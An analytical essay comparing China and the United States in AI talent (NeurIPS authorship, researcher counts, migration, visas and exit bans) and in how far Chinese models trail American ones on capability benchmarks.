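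The best evidence for China's lead is a simpler count that covers every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025. The AI World team recorded each author's institution for *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025). *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that China passed the United States in papers presented and that Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. The count of institutions doesn't show where people studied, but it agrees with the other two counts on which country is ahead. China's lead in NeurIPS research is very probably real, but modest.

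The Economist projected that researchers based in China could outnumber those in America two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. That projection may become hard to check using NeurIPS papers. In March 2026 the conference's organizers announced that they would not review papers from institutions under American sanctions, including dozens of Chinese companies and institutions. They withdrew the rule four days later and apologized, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then the China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation had cut funding for scientists applying to attend and called for a boycott. If many Chinese researchers send their work elsewhere, China's share of NeurIPS papers will fall even if its research is as good as before.

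### Fifty thousand researchers, half of them students

Digital Science, a company that maintains a large database of research publications, counts everyone who actively publishes on AI. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reported that China had 30,000 active AI researchers and that in 2024 it published as many AI papers as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. 凤凰网 quotes more recent figures from the company of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States. Hiring and graduation alone can hardly explain a 70% increase in China's total in so short a time, so part of it probably comes from a change in who counts as active.

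Digital Science found that 47% of China's AI researchers are students, compared with 30% in the West. If those shares apply to the newer totals, China has about 27,000 AI researchers who are not students and the United States has about 9,800. China's advantage would still be large, at 2.8 times as many researchers, down from 3.6 when students are counted. Relative to population, China has slightly fewer active AI researchers, about 36 per million people compared with 41 in the United States.

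Counts of AI researchers should give students some weight, because doctoral students run many of the experiments behind published AI research, and one who publishes at NeurIPS this year may be working at DeepSeek next year. But like the teenagers who took PISA, these students will matter more if human-level AI is ten years away than if it is two.

Another report gives almost the same total for China but describes it as still catching up with the United States. According to Zhang (2025), in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, the report put China's AI research workforce at 52,000 in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. Since the totals for China nearly match, the two counts must differ greatly in whom they include for the United States. Such totals depend so much on definitions that a ratio between countries means little unless the same people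 counted both sides in the same way.

### How elite is a NeurIPS author?

Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field. MacroPolo called them roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, a label that seems to come from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and about a quarter in both 2022 and 2025. But that rate applies to papers, so a weak researcher with a strong co-author can also be counted in the top 20%.

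The group has also grown fast. Authors submitted 6,614 papers in 2019 and more than 21,000 in 2025. The average number of authors per paper rose too, from 3.9 in MacroPolo's 2019 sample to 4.7 in its 2022 sample and between six and seven in The Economist's 2025 sample. A typical accepted paper now adds six or seven people to the count of elite researchers, including some who ran one experiment or supervised from a distance.

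The Economist also looked at lead authors alone. In 2025, for the first time, more papers had a lead author based in China than one based in America or in Europe. Long author lists therefore can't account for all of China's lead, though they would exaggerate it if Chinese papers had more authors than American ones.

The conference picks a small number of papers for oral presentation, and MacroPolo also used their authors as a stand-in for the top 2% of researchers. It looked up all 955 authors from 2022, so this result had no sampling error. The United States was "far and away the leading destination" for this group, when Chinese-educated researchers already made up nearly half of the wider group.

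That result fits poorly with the bell-curve argument, which predicts that China's advantage should grow as the standard rises. But it counts researchers by where they work, so it partly reflects how American universities and companies attract the best researchers from everywhere, including China. It is also four years old, and the wider group has changed a lot since then.

### The people who stopped publishing

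The leading American labs publish little about their best models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and had held back some papers on generative AI for six months. DeepSeek, by contrast, has published detailed papers on how it built its models.

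A paper at a top conference improves a student's chances of getting a job at a leading technology company. People who take such jobs start out with more publications than colleagues who become professors, but they tend to lose that lead. Someone who joins OpenAI after a doctorate may therefore disappear from the NeurIPS counts just as they begin frontier work. Google's fall from first place in the ranking of workplaces could equally mean that it lost ground in research or that its researchers now publish less of their work.

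Ma and Yang acknowledge that their sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry, but maintain that this doesn't change the direction of the results for the United States and China. They may be right about the trend, since a change of 13 points in three years is hard to attribute to the sample's bias alone. The ranking is less certain. China's lead, applied to all 25,677 authors, comes to about 1,600 people, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together probably employ more researchers and engineers than that. Chinese companies also have staff who haven't published, so adding everyone in industry might not reverse the order, but the NeurIPS data can't rule out a reversal.

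Even a complete count of authors would miss many of the skills a frontier lab needs. Many NeurIPS papers test a new method on a few chips, while a team training a frontier model has to keep many thousands of chips working together for weeks. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A frontier team must also choose its data and settings from small trial runs, and it can waste millions of dollars if it misjudges which results will still hold when the model is hundreds of times larger.

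People mostly learn to train very large models on the job, at companies that own many chips. A country could have thousands of excellent researchers but only a few hundred who have ever worked on a very large training run. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot employ some people with this experience, since they have trained very large models. No public count shows how many such people China or the United States has.

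### Famous papers and prizes

If raw counts mislead, one alternative is to look only at the most important work. China does well on citations overall, with more than 40% of the world's "citation attention" in AI, according to Digital Science. But MacroPolo had already warned against citation measures because survey papers attract easy citations, some groups of researchers agree to cite one another, and people tend to notice work from their own circles. It also found that China's share of AI research is much larger in citation studies that cover a very large number of papers and set a low bar for inclusion.

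The most cited study of this century is a 2015 paper by four researchers on ResNet, a type of neural network, according to a Nature analysis quoted by 凤凰网. Before ResNet, networks with very many layers were hard to train. In ResNet, each block of layers learns only a correction, which the network adds to the block's input, so information can pass through a very deep network without getting lost. Nearly all of today's language models use this method.

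All four authors were Chinese and worked at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. The lead author, Kaiming He, studied at Tsinghua, earned his doctorate in Hong Kong, and is now a professor at MIT who also works at Google DeepMind. The other three later joined Chinese companies. The paper is evidence that researchers from China, working in China, can produce major ideas, but it came from an American company's lab, and its best-known author now works in the United States.

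In 2017, eight people at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind almost every current language model. None of them had studied in China. Two papers are too few to rank countries by, and both reflect the talent pool of a decade ago.

Recent prizes look better for China. One of the four best-paper awards at NeurIPS in 2025 went to a team led by researchers from Alibaba's Qwen group. The team improved attention, the mechanism a language model uses to work out which earlier words matter most. Teams led from American universities won two awards, and a group in Europe won the other. The Qwen award at least shows that one of the labs in the race can produce research that judges rank among the year's best. Conference prizes are only a small part of the evidence on whether Chinese labs originate as much as they borrow.

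### Who works at the frontier labs

The most direct evidence comes from the names on the labs' own papers. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* compares the people behind five DeepSeek papers with those credited on the system card (a report on safety testing) for o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024.

| Group | People | Average citations | Median citations |
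|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all contributors with data | 211 | over 1,000 | 249 |
| DeepSeek, key team | – | 1,554 | 501 |
| OpenAI, o1 authors | 265 | 4,403 | 338 |

OpenAI's authors have about four times as many citations on average as DeepSeek's, but the medians are fairly close. A few people with enormous citation counts raise OpenAI's average. Its typical author had a slightly better citation record than DeepSeek's typical contributor, but a worse one than the typical member of DeepSeek's key team. The comparison is rough, because citations build up with age and a safety report credits different kinds of staff than a technical paper does, but it suggests that OpenAI's advantage in published reputation came from those few people.

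DeepSeek's R1 model came close to o1 in January 2025, so a lab could get near the frontier without many people or many famous scientists. DeepSeek's 211 contributors amount to less than half a percent of the 51,000 AI researchers that Digital Science now counts in China.

Nearly all of DeepSeek's researchers had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for school or work, according to the Hoover Institution. This is strong evidence that Chinese universities can staff at least one leading lab by themselves.

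American labs also hire graduates of Chinese universities. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in 2025, a leaked list showed that half of the original researchers came from China. The Economist examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The GPT-5 figure is lower partly because the list included people in marketing, design and management as well as researchers.

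In his Washington Post article, Ma argued that America's rapid progress depends heavily on researchers from China, and he urged the US government to lift the restrictions on Chinese graduate students that date from Donald Trump's first term.

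## Is China still losing its best AI researchers to the United States?

China loses far fewer of its best AI researchers to the United States than it used to. In 2018, about three-quarters of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree worked outside China, and 85% of those were in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*. By 2025, more than two-thirds worked in China. But most Chinese researchers who had already settled in America have stayed, and American labs still depend heavily on them.

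Most of China's gain in AI talent comes from people who never left. Far fewer went abroad and came back, though some of them are very senior, and hardly any are foreigners who moved to China. People often mix up these three groups when they argue about "brain drain."

The Carnegie Endowment and The Economist both counted NeurIPS authors and got similar figures for the share China now keeps. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Carnegie found that 57% of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The Economist found that about a third had stayed in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025.

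The number of these researchers working abroad has still grown, because there are so many more of them than before. If Carnegie's sample is typical of all NeurIPS authors, about 1,900 people with Chinese first degrees worked outside China in 2022 and about 4,500 in 2025. The number working in China rose from about 2,500 to about 10,100. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, noted that China-educated people's share of AI researchers in the United States had risen by four percentage points. So the United States is still gaining Chinese researchers, but much more slowly than China is.

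### The ones who never leave

A country that keeps its AI students for graduate school will probably keep them as researchers. In the 2022 data, 90% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in China stayed in China to work, and 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024).

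The Economist's figures suggest that about three-fifths of the Chinese graduates in its 2025 sample continued their studies in China. Among those who took a graduate degree abroad, 28% had come back, up from 12% in 2019. A rough calculation with these numbers shows where China's gain comes from:

- studied on in China and stayed: 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%
- went abroad and returned: 0.4 × 0.28 = 11%

The total of 65% is close to the 68% that The Economist measured, although the 90% comes from an earlier year. If the return rate had stayed at 12%, the total would have been 59%, so the rise in returns explains only about 6 points of the roughly 35-point increase since 2019. Nearly all the rest must come from people who never went abroad.

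DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a lab that relies on researchers who have spent their whole careers in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people behind the company's first five major papers. Of 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 (55.2%) had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share hardly changed, at 145 of 271 (53.5%).

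A core team of 31 people appears on all seven papers. Only ten of them had spent their whole careers in China, so the core looks more international than the rest of the company. But The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Short visits could explain part of the difference, since 31 of the 49 authors with American affiliations in the 2025 study had spent just one year in the United States.

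Mistaken identity probably also explains some of it. Zegart and Johnston took their career histories from OpenAlex, a research catalog that uses software to decide which papers belong to the same person. This is hard with Chinese names in Latin letters because many people share the same spelling. The American institutions where DeepSeek's authors supposedly worked include Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a cancer center in Texas. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his hedge fund in Hangzhou. Another researcher, Minghua Zhang of Stony Brook University, whom the study cites as having spent many years in America, has the same name as a climate scientist who has long taught there.

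OpenAlex has known errors in its author and affiliation records. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, described a record that seemed to combine an author with an unrelated biomedical researcher. OpenAlex acknowledges in *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* that its catalog still links some papers to the wrong organizations.

Errors like these mostly add foreign jobs that people never had, so the true share of DeepSeek authors with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 53.5%. The errors probably also inflate the average citation count of the 80 authors with any American affiliation, which is 4,108 in the update.

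The Hoover studies also conclude that America trains researchers who then leave, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But the studies sampled people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them would be expected to end up there. An estimate of how many Chinese researchers leave America would have to start with a sample of people who were in the country.

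### The ones already in America

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, revisits MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. In 2019, 100 of them had a first degree from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

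Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the 41 at companies worked for one of seven very large ones, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

With a sample of only a hundred people, the true share who went to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even 18% over six years would be a slow loss, and those years included the pandemic, a trade war and a series of criminal cases against Chinese scientists. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well America had kept these people. He estimated that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research.

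### Why both numbers can be right

The return rate could more than double even though 87% of Chinese researchers stayed in America, because the two figures describe different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were in the United States in 2019, which excludes anyone who had already gone home. The Economist looked at everyone with a foreign graduate degree who published in a given year, including people who returned to China straight after graduating and people who had studied in countries other than the United States.

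Suppose there were 1,000 Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees in 2019. By The Economist's figure, 120 had returned to China and 880 were still abroad. If a tenth of those 880 went home over the next six years, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, the share who had returned would rise from 12% to 21% (208 people), even though nine in ten of those abroad in 2019 hadn't gone back.

Newer graduates could easily account for the rest of the rise. If they made up between half and two-thirds of the 2025 group, about a third of them would need to have returned to bring the overall rate to 28%. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas gave Nikkei Asia a similar estimate, saying that 70% of the AI researchers around them stay and 30% go back.

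The 28% may slightly overstate the return rate for all Chinese researchers, because those who go home to professorships keep publishing, while those who join secretive American labs often don't. But the rate could rise further, because many recent graduates haven't yet decided where to settle. *China AI Atlas*, an anonymous data site, finds that researchers often return years after finishing their doctorates and that recent groups of graduates are far larger than older ones.

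Surveys conflict on whether Chinese doctoral students overseas intend to return to China. Mint cites an official American census in which four out of five of the 6,700 Chinese citizens who received US doctorates in the year to June 2024 intended to stay in the US. It also cites a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, in which 59% planned to return, up from 38% a year earlier. The census is a much better source because it tries to reach every graduate, but it covers all subjects and is older, so it would not show any sharp change since 2024.

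China's Education Ministry counted 535,600 students returning from abroad in 2025, up from 415,600 in 2023. These are the largest return figures but the least useful for this question, because most of the students had nothing to do with frontier AI and many probably never planned to stay abroad.

### Do a few senior returnees matter more than the totals?

Chinese companies are recruiting hard in America. When Meta said in April 2026 that it would lay off a tenth of its staff, the Beijing headhunter Allen Sun booked a trip to Menlo Park, where Meta is based. He told Mint that some of his clients had authorized him to match or beat Silicon Valley salaries. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025.

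Mint also reports that American companies generally still pay much more and demand shorter hours. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao about Chinese offers of 2 to 3 million yuan a year (very roughly $300,000 to $400,000) for technical management jobs, according to The Business Times' *归国者*. By comparison, Meta was offering some researchers packages of $100 million in 2025. Chinese firms may be able to compete for most researchers, but they apparently can't match American pay for the handful whom American companies want most.

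Some very senior people have gone anyway:

- **Wu Yonghui** was a vice president of research at Google and helped develop its Gemini models. He joined ByteDance in 2025 and heads research at its AI arm.
- **Yao Shunyu** worked at OpenAI on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He is now chief AI scientist at Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat.
- **Yang Zhilin** took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and worked on AI research at Google and Meta. He went home and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

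Yang was one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Another founded a company, two took leading posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. A table of totals would count Yang's return as a 1% loss for America, which understates its effect because he started one of the labs that now compete with American ones.

People like Wu are valuable for their experience with very large training runs. They know which expensive experiments failed at Google or OpenAI, so their new colleagues don't have to repeat them. They can also organize a team of hundreds and perhaps persuade former colleagues to join them.

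But knowledge of how a lab works goes out of date. Someone who left an American lab in 2025 knows how it worked then, which should help a Chinese company catch up much more than get ahead. Good judgment about which ideas to try lasts longer, but it is harder to measure.

DeepSeek also shows that a lab can get close to the frontier without a famous returnee in charge, though Moonshot, another of China's best labs, has one. ByteDance and Tencent will be more informative cases, because both were already rich and had large AI teams before Wu and Yao arrived. Tencent has said that work on its Hunyuan models picked up considerably after Yao joined, but it is not a neutral judge of its own recruit.

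A few senior returnees probably have a disproportionate effect, mainly by helping Chinese labs catch up sooner. But they don't make up for the 87 who stayed. American labs still have far more people who have worked on the most advanced models, and many of those people are from China.

Recruiters and founders interviewed in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* described selective movement in both directions between China and the United States. One of them, Will Wang, left Apple in 2018 and later founded a smart-glasses company in Shenzhen. He went to China for its engineers and factories, and said he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley if he had wanted to lead in AI.

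### Hardly any foreigners come

China has also tried to recruit foreign scientists with a special visa and generous research grants, but the results so far are poor. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of an October article in The New York Times, cites the Carnegie study's finding that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved in the opposite direction.

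The ratio counts people from America who work in China but leaves out Chinese researchers who return home. In Carnegie's sample of 10,280 authors, it would mean about 1,200 people with Chinese first degrees working in the United States and only about 40 with American first degrees working in China. Some of those 40 may well be Chinese citizens who went to college in America, so the number of Americans could be even lower.

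The United States also draws far more researchers from the rest of the world than China does. About 2,300 of the authors working in the United States took their first degree in another country, compared with about 125 of those working in China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* names India and South Korea, along with China, as important sources of researchers for the United States.

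The United States partly offsets China's larger population by attracting researchers from other countries. An exceptional student from Mumbai or Seoul is far more likely to end up at an American lab than at a Chinese one. But America's supply of researchers, unlike China's, depends heavily on immigration policy.

### Visas and exit bans

American policy has become less welcoming since 2018. That year the first Trump administration began restricting student visas, and there was talk of banning Chinese students completely. Under the China Initiative, federal prosecutors pursued scientists suspected of having undisclosed ties to China, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

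The government later canceled the China Initiative, but members of Congress called for its return in July 2025, according to *In the race to attract the world’s smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025). Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' links to Chinese institutions. The second Trump administration also added a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main way American companies hire skilled foreigners.

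Some scientists have left because of all this. Lu Wuyuan, a medical researcher who had spent three decades in America and become a citizen, told Mint that he moved to Shanghai in 2020 after a federal health agency spent two years investigating his ties to China. McCarthy and colleagues counted at least 85 scientists who left American institutions for full-time posts at Chinese ones between the start of 2024 and September 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Only "over half a dozen" were AI experts, but the count covered research institutions and so excluded people who joined companies.

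Discouraging students is likely to do more damage than driving out professors, because many people stay where they go to graduate school. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) reports that Chinese enrollment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. Counts of people leaving America omit talented students who never came because they couldn't get a visa or no longer wanted one.

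China has started to stop some people from leaving. The best-known case is Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, which moved to Singapore in July 2025 and closed its operations in China. According to The Business Times, a source close to the company told Lianhe Zaobao that it moved partly because Washington had scrutinized an American investment in it, and partly because Anthropic had cut off Chinese users from the Claude models it relied on.

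Meta then planned to buy Manus for $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation and reportedly barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. Regulators believed that Manus had harmed the national interest by taking 40 key technical staff and their data abroad.

Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài* reports that the authorities have since tightened travel restrictions on other AI entrepreneurs and researchers, and even on their spouses and children. Another company, MiroMind, had arranged visas for some of its Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore, where they could use foreign computing power. Regulators warned the company in March 2026, and its backer, Chen Tianqiao, separated its Chinese business from its global one. New rules also allow exit bans lasting months or years for citizens who break export controls in ways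 that threaten China's industrial or technological security.

These measures can't explain much of the rise in the share of researchers who stay in China. The researchers in the 2025 counts had submitted their papers by that spring, before the Manus case began. Better jobs at home and earlier trouble with American visas are more likely causes. From 2026 on, it will be harder to tell how many stay because they want to.

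Exit bans may also deter the people China is trying to attract. A researcher in California with an offer from Beijing now has to consider whether they and their family could leave again. Damien Ma told Lianhe Zaobao that incentives keep talent far better than coercion. If he is right, China could keep more of the people it already has but attract fewer returnees like Wu and Yang.

Either country's rules will take years to have their full effect. Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, told The New York Times that most of the researchers now in America had decided to come years ago, and that the country's appeal could fade over decades. The rules will therefore matter much less if human-level AI arrives within a few years than if it takes until the 2040s.

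## How far behind are Chinese models, and do their labs invent or follow?

Most AI researchers trained at Chinese universities now stay in China, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three to seven months on most general measures. The gap is wider on some specialized skills and on tests whose questions are secret. Chinese labs have developed methods that other labs use, mostly ways to make models cheaper to train or run, but American labs have usually been first with large new abilities.

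### How to measure a gap in months

A 30-point difference on an AI test means little by itself. We can convert it into a time lag by finding when an American model first scored at least as high as the Chinese model.

gap = date of the Chinese model − date when an American model first reached its score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached around September 1, 2026. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, which put it 64 days behind. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The gap is only 52 days if counted to October 23, when paying developers could already use K3.1 Pro.

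This method tends to make the gap look small. Suppose the best American score jumps from 320 to 340 in September, and a Chinese model scores 321 in November. The Chinese model is barely better than the much older American model that scored 320, but it counts as only two months behind because the first American model above 321 came out in September.

A model can be only a short time behind and still be much less capable. The best American model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, about 31 points more than Fable 5.1, the best American model ten weeks earlier.

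Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every model to take the lead since 2023 has been American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average up to December 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, a score of 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8, which puts DeepSeek about seven and a half months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 runs from 141 to 147.2. The lag would be about five months at the high end and more than 11 months at the low end, where V3.2 would match a model OpenAI released in December 2024. Differences of a month or two between published estimates therefore mean very little.

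Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, in 2026. Those two figures don't quite match, because the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. American progress may have sped up in 2026, or the counting method may have understated the gap.

Not all Chinese models are open-weight. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, so a comparison limited to open-weight models could miss the best Chinese one.

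### Why the estimates disagree

Questions from public tests end up online and in training data, so developers can train their models on them, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public tests with eight private ones. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were so few tests, but the gap was about twice as wide on the private tests, which suggests that public scores make Chinese models look closer than they are.

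Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 tests. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Those results made K3 look nearly as good as the best American models.

A week later, British and American government testers published a much less favorable result. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test uses 41 flaws from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

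The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 never did. The testers also simulated an attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the attack once in ten tries. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what customers can do with them.

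The gap in cybersecurity isn't always wider than in other skills. CAISI, the American half of that team, examined a Chinese model released in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model from six months earlier, while its cyber ability matched that of one from only four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, the British half, put the same model four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks.

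The results for GLM-5.2 and K3 look contradictory mainly because of a sudden American advance in April. That month, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. A sudden advance immediately widens the gap in ability, but the gap in months grows only as time passes. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

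At the other extreme, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. It relied on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ratings convert into the chance that voters prefer one model to another:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

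In the last full week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). With a 39-point gap, voters would prefer Gemini to Kimi only about 56% of the time.

But K3 was in 22nd place, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, still had 1,503 points, so every Chinese model on the list was more than nine months behind. Opus 4.6 was also level with Fable 5.2, a far stronger model released nine months later. Voters asking ordinary questions apparently can't tell the two apart, so Arena is a poor test of which lab is closest to human-level AI.

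None of these tests covers models that labs keep to themselves. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores earlier with private models. What matters for building human-level AI first is the gap between the labs:

gap between labs = public gap + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If American labs held a finished model for four months before releasing it and Chinese labs for one (both numbers are invented), a public gap of three months would be a real gap of six. Outsiders don't know either delay. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see its unreleased models, estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. But he wants the US government to protect that lead, so he is not a neutral source.

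### Has the gap narrowed since DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*). A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Nvidia's shares fell almost 20% within days of R1's release, and many people concluded that China had nearly caught up.

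Whether the gap has narrowed since then depends a lot on the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, almost ten months behind the first closed model at its level. R1 came out less than four weeks later, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind. The gap has narrowed dramatically if measured from V3, but it has changed only modestly since R1.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, measures the difference in average scores instead. The gap was almost zero when R1 came out and has been wider since, according to Mozilla's results in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Epoch's earlier estimates come from the list of studies in its *Open-weight models*.

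| Source | What it compares | Early or middle 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, gap at release | 130 days (R1) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Epoch AI | ECI, open and closed models | about 3 months (published October 2025) | 4 months (since January 2026) |
| Business Standard, citing Mozilla | Average test scores | close to 0 points | 3.3 points |
| AISI | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |

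Two of these measures show a narrower gap and two show a slightly wider one. Mozilla's measure is the weakest guide to change over time, because differences between models shrink on any test once most of them get nearly everything right. SemiAnalysis avoids this problem by dividing the history into eras and judging each era's models by the tests that mattered then.

Mozilla also estimates the gap from the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models therefore lead by 0.8 of a doubling (4.4 ÷ 5.5). Open models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5), so at these rates they would catch up in about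 11 months.

That would be in the summer of 2027, but small changes in either rate move the date by years. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also used data that end on September 1, before the 31-point American rise on Raschka's index.

The gap has stayed in the same range for almost two years. That is impressive, because American models improved enormously over that time, and Chinese labs had to improve just as fast, with much less computing power, to keep the gap from widening.

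### The case that Chinese labs follow

Gwern Branwen, an American writer on AI, argues that Chinese labs are fast followers, able to reproduce an American advance quickly but unlikely to make the next one. In this view, Chinese research culture rewards safe, incremental work, so researchers have little reason to spend two years on an idea that will probably fail.

Branwen drew partly on what Steve Hsu, the physicist behind the bell-curve estimate, said after a trip to China, and some readers thought Branwen had paraphrased him too freely. Hsu's own account, in a 2024 podcast, was more optimistic about China than Branwen's. Hsu said that scientists, investors and technologists there had a "quiet confidence" that the United States could not stop China's rise, and that China was "not going to fall way behind in the race for AGI." He conceded that China might not fully catch up in chipmaking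 for some years.

These remarks don't settle the argument over originality. Hsu was talking mainly about chips and national plans, and a country can avoid falling far behind by following well. His contacts also had money and careers that depended on Chinese technology. Still, his trip isn't evidence that Chinese labs had no interest in human-level AI.

The best evidence for Branwen's view is who did what first. American companies published the transformer, showed with GPT-3 how much language models gain from size alone, turned such models into a popular chatbot, and released the first reasoning model. Chinese labs then produced good versions of each. *Interconnects*, a newsletter about open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

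Some Chinese AI leaders have made the same criticism. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China could not remain a follower forever.

Besides culture, another possible cause is a shortage of computing power. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, points out that the shortage leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas. Someone with few chips has good reason to use them on a method known to work. If the shortage is the main cause, Chinese labs would take more risks as soon as they had more chips, whereas a cautious culture would take much longer to change.

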